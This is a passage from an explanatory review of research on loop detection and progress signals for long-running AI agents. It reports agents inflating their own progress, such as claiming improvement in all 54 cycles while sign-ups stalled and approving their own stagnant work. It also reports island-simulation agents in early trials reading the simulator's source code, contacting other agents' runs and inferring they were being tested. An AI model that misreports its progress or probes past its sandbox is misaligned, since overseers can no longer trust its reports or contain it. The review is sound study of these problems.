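Exact matching misses some loops in agents that operate a computer screen, because two clicks on the same dead button may land a few pixels apart. *CANDID* (2026) therefore looks for several recent actions of the same type aimed at nearly the same place, as well as repeated scrolling or waiting and repeated typing of identical text. A language model then has to confirm that the agent is making no progress. The model isn't given the evidence that triggered the check, to avoid biasing its answer.

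It is difficult to decide whether a detector should compare results as well as actions. If it looks only at actions, it will interrupt an agent whose job is to read a pressure gauge every minute. If it also requires identical results, as Chen and colleagues do, an agent could forever call a tool that includes the current time in its output, because every call would count as new. This is the noisy television problem again, but it affects the safeguard instead of the reward.

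Another approach is to compare the notes an agent writes to itself. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each with no task, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note for the next. The software converted these notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The agent received a moderate warning above 70% similarity and a strong one above 80%, but it was free to ignore both.

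The warnings rarely appeared in such short runs, so the study does not show whether they work, but its results show how hard it would be to define what they should catch. In seven runs, the agents invented projects, such as an algorithm based on the trails of ants. In four, they ran experiments on themselves, and in the other seven, including all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, they developed theories about their own nature. An agent that spends ten cycles on its own nature may be fixated, but it can avoid a similarity warning by rewording the same idea.

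None of these safeguards measures learning. The table compares them with a signal that would.

| Safeguard | What it measures | What it can miss | What it can wrongly interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Actions taken | Any waste before the limit | Long, productive work |
| Repeat detector | Identical or nearly identical actions | Pointless actions that vary | Monitoring and waiting |
| State check | Whether anything has changed | Pointless changes | Reading and planning |
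| Similarity warning | Resemblance between notes | Old ideas in new words | Steady work on one problem |
| Learning progress | Improvement in prediction or skill | Endless learnable trivia | A plateau before a breakthrough |

### Stopping a loop without solving the task

An agent that stops repeating itself does not necessarily do anything more useful. Chen and colleagues compared several treatments for Qwen3-8B on programming exercises that require many tool calls. In one, they blocked duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. In another, they prompted the agent to reflect in writing when it got stuck. In a third, they trained the model with a penalty for every looping step, which is close to a boredom signal that acts during training.

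Their own method, DeLoop, also changes the model's weights. It finds a looping action in one of the agent's past runs and pairs it with the first later action that broke the loop. Training then makes the model prefer the second action in the situation where it had chosen the first. This doesn't require labels for which runs succeeded.

| Treatment | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
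|---|---|---|---|
| None, with summaries | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Reflect when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Penalize loops in training | 15.0% | 24.7% | – |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| None, with full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |

The penalty removed almost three-quarters of the loops, but the agent solved no more tasks. DeLoop removed even more loops but raised the share of tasks solved by less than one percentage point, or about two of the 300 tasks. Letting the agent read its full history helped it more than either, although it still looped in 29% of tasks. Refusals blocked repeated calls, but the agent still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without them.

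The saving in steps is large and useful, but removing loops would not explain all of it. From the averages that Chen and colleagues give, runs without a loop took about nine steps before training, well above the 4.7 reached after it. The trained agent may have found shorter solutions or, less usefully, stopped sooner on tasks it was going to fail.

DeLoop helped larger models more, raising the share of tasks solved from 45.1% to 52.3% with a 14-billion-parameter model and from 37.7% to 44.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Perhaps the larger models more often had a better action available once they stopped repeating the old one.

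### Can an agent judge its own progress?

The easiest progress signal to get from a language-model agent is its own report of its progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested a very simple version in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. They required agents handling customers' telephone problems to end each message with a tag indicating whether they were gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished, then compared the tags with the actual state of the simulated system.

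GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage of a task correctly at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. Most of the wrong tags in the middle of a task named a stage that the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, was right every time in the middle of a task when the researchers ignored some formatting errors, but it recognized a finished task only 48.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse at the end than in the middle.

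This late caution may come partly from how the models interpreted the tag. Some tasks ended with a transfer to a human, and an agent could reasonably regard those as unfinished. Still, software that relied on these reports could keep an agent working after the task was done. It is also much easier for an agent to report its stage in a fixed procedure than to report whether it learned anything in the last hour of research.

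Agents also tend to report improvement where there is none. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent could not see the simulator. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them.

The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. When the agent's claims were trusted, it accepted later changes that lost 19% of the best result it had reached. When a stronger model decided after reading all the files and every edit, 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Keeping a change only if the simulator showed more sign-ups worked better than trusting the agent. Telling the agent only whether a change had passed worked almost as well as giving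 it the numbers, averaging 110 sign-ups compared with 113.

This is good evidence that a progress signal should come from outside the agent's own account, but the study is a small pilot in a preliminary draft. The simulator also made progress unusually easy to measure. It reused the same random numbers in every cycle, so sign-ups changed only when the website did. If an average of 113 real users signed up independently each cycle, chance alone would typically change the count by about 15 from one cycle to the next, and the signal would show false progress, as it does for other agents.

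Park and Choi began the project after watching an agent run a real web service for six weeks. The agent approved its own work in every cycle it evaluated, mostly for producing new analysis, while the service stagnated. They replaced its self-assessment with a separate program that counts how many days the service's figures have been flat. Once the count passes a set threshold, the program rejects any cycle that only adds analysis or rewords policy. This rule is effectively a narrow boredom signal, since it makes the agent change its methods but not abandon the service. They report that the agent's behaviour reversed, but this was a single case, and their controlled experiment did not test the rule.

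### Thirty hours on an island

Unlike most of these agents, the 13 in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had no assigned task. Each spent 30 hours alone on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, saw the island only as text, and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its conversation history. It kept only its own files, including a diary and a list of things it had learned.

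A file describing the agent's character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The software did not measure boredom or learning. When the agent stopped, it received a request to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The agents climbed, stacked cubes into towers, drew patterns on the ground and invented sports. Agent 9 reached the highest point in its second hour, then discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at cubes arranged like pins. In its thirteenth hour it found that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

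Agents sometimes checked whether an achievement was real. Agent 10 celebrated a run of 50 juggling catches, then noticed from the timing that the cube had never been in the air. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The agents' activities were less reliably varied over the full 30 hours. From its fifteenth hour on, even agent 9 settled into making a different ground pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session, it would read its list of finished figures and choose one that was not on it. Its figures included a heart, an anchor and a butterfly, and then a sailboat to go with the anchor.

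Whether agent 12 was fixated depends on what one thinks it was still learning. It wrote a program that arranged the cubes into a Christmas tree and steered around the ones already in place, so it may have learned something about planning. But making a new picture each hour resembles OMNI's example of endlessly rearranging silverware. None of the usual safeguards would have flagged this behavior, because the agent never repeated a figure. The length of its notes would not have revealed any fixation either, because the agents' files generally kept growing at a roughly steady rate.

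### Did telling them they were easily bored help?

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the character file and saw no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up. This is some evidence that the words about boredom had little effect, but it is not conclusive. The researchers removed the whole file, not just the sentence about boredom, and also shortened the general instructions. They compared the agents by which activities appeared in their memories, so an agent that drew figures for one hour would look the same as one that drew them for 25.

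Agents running on other models, five on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, received the full character file but took up a much narrower range of activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or organizing their files. The model therefore seems to matter more than the character description.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose a task less often when the prompt described it in discouraging terms. But a prompt that makes a task sound dull has the same effect whether or not the agent is still learning from the task, and a boredom signal would have to respond to that difference.

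The hourly resets may have done more to prevent fixation than the character file. In earlier trials without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Cloos and colleagues found that clearing the conversation every hour helped, though they don't quantify the improvement. The resets run on a timer, much like Muraven's goal fatigue, and don't depend on any measure of the agent's progress. They did not stop agent 12, whose list of finished figures survived every reset and gave it a cue for what to do next.

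### Useful discoveries and lasting mistakes

The researchers then gave the 13 experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island.

| Task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
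| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The gains came from the agents' notes. Agent 2 built six towers on average, but only two after the researchers deleted every mention of making cubes with the rock. Agent 1 took a minute to throw a block onto the highest point, but 19 minutes without its notes on throwing in mid-jump.

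Free exploration therefore taught these agents skills they could use later. This is not evidence that boredom was the cause, because they were compared with agents that had no experience. Thirty hours of random activity, or of practice at assigned tasks, might have taught them as much.

Notes also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 wrote that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers were among the shortest, and they grew taller after the researchers deleted this advice. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and told its future self not to waste time on it. Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform in 30 hours, while the other agents did so by combining a jump with a forward move.

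A progress signal could make this kind of mistake worse. If an agent believes that climbing is impossible, it stops trying, its success rate stays at zero, and the signal gives it no reason to try again. Retrying anyway can break the cycle. Agent 9 had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to the highest point. For the same reason, CURIOUS kept choosing some goals at random, including ones at which it had never succeeded.

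### Self-direction and oversight

Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent's self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken oversight. They argue that a factory robot should not improvise, and that agents that play need extra monitoring and places built for play.

Their early trials support the warning. Before they sealed the agents off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code that defined the island, and some found other agents' runs and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment, and started writing notes about what it was testing. Reading the source code is an efficient way to learn how a world works, so a reward for learning would have given agents even more reason to do it.

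The opposite risk is that agents abandon difficult work. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that some agents dropped an idea after one negative result, even though a bug was the more likely explanation. Others kept training with the same method and settings after mediocre results. A general instruction to get bored sooner might reduce this repetition but would worsen the tendency to give up too early.

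### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give a long-running agent a measure of its own learning, use that measure to determine when the agent moves on, and compare the results with those of the same agent without the measure. None of these studies does this, and nobody may have published such a test. The loop penalty in *DeLoop* responds to repetition. The website experiment used the sign-up count to choose which changes to keep, but not when to move on. The island agents had only a sentence about boredom, and the commitments in Station made agents stay rather than move on.

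The human evidence can't fill this gap, because *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models and people choose goals differently.

Such a test should include tasks that are impossible, tasks that give random results, tasks that offer endless easy variations, and tasks that show no progress until a late breakthrough. To measure learning without changing the model's weights, the experimenters could periodically give one fresh copy of the agent its latest notes and another fresh copy an older version, then compare their results on problems the agent has not seen. They would have to count both the time lost on hopeless tasks and the number of hard tasks abandoned too early, because a signal can easily improve one at the expense of the other.

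The test would also need a group of agents that switch tasks equally often but at times unrelated to their progress. In Yu and colleagues' boredom experiment, agents given rewards copied from another agent did almost as well as the agent that earned them. Without a similar group, a good result might mean only that agents benefit from an occasional fresh start.
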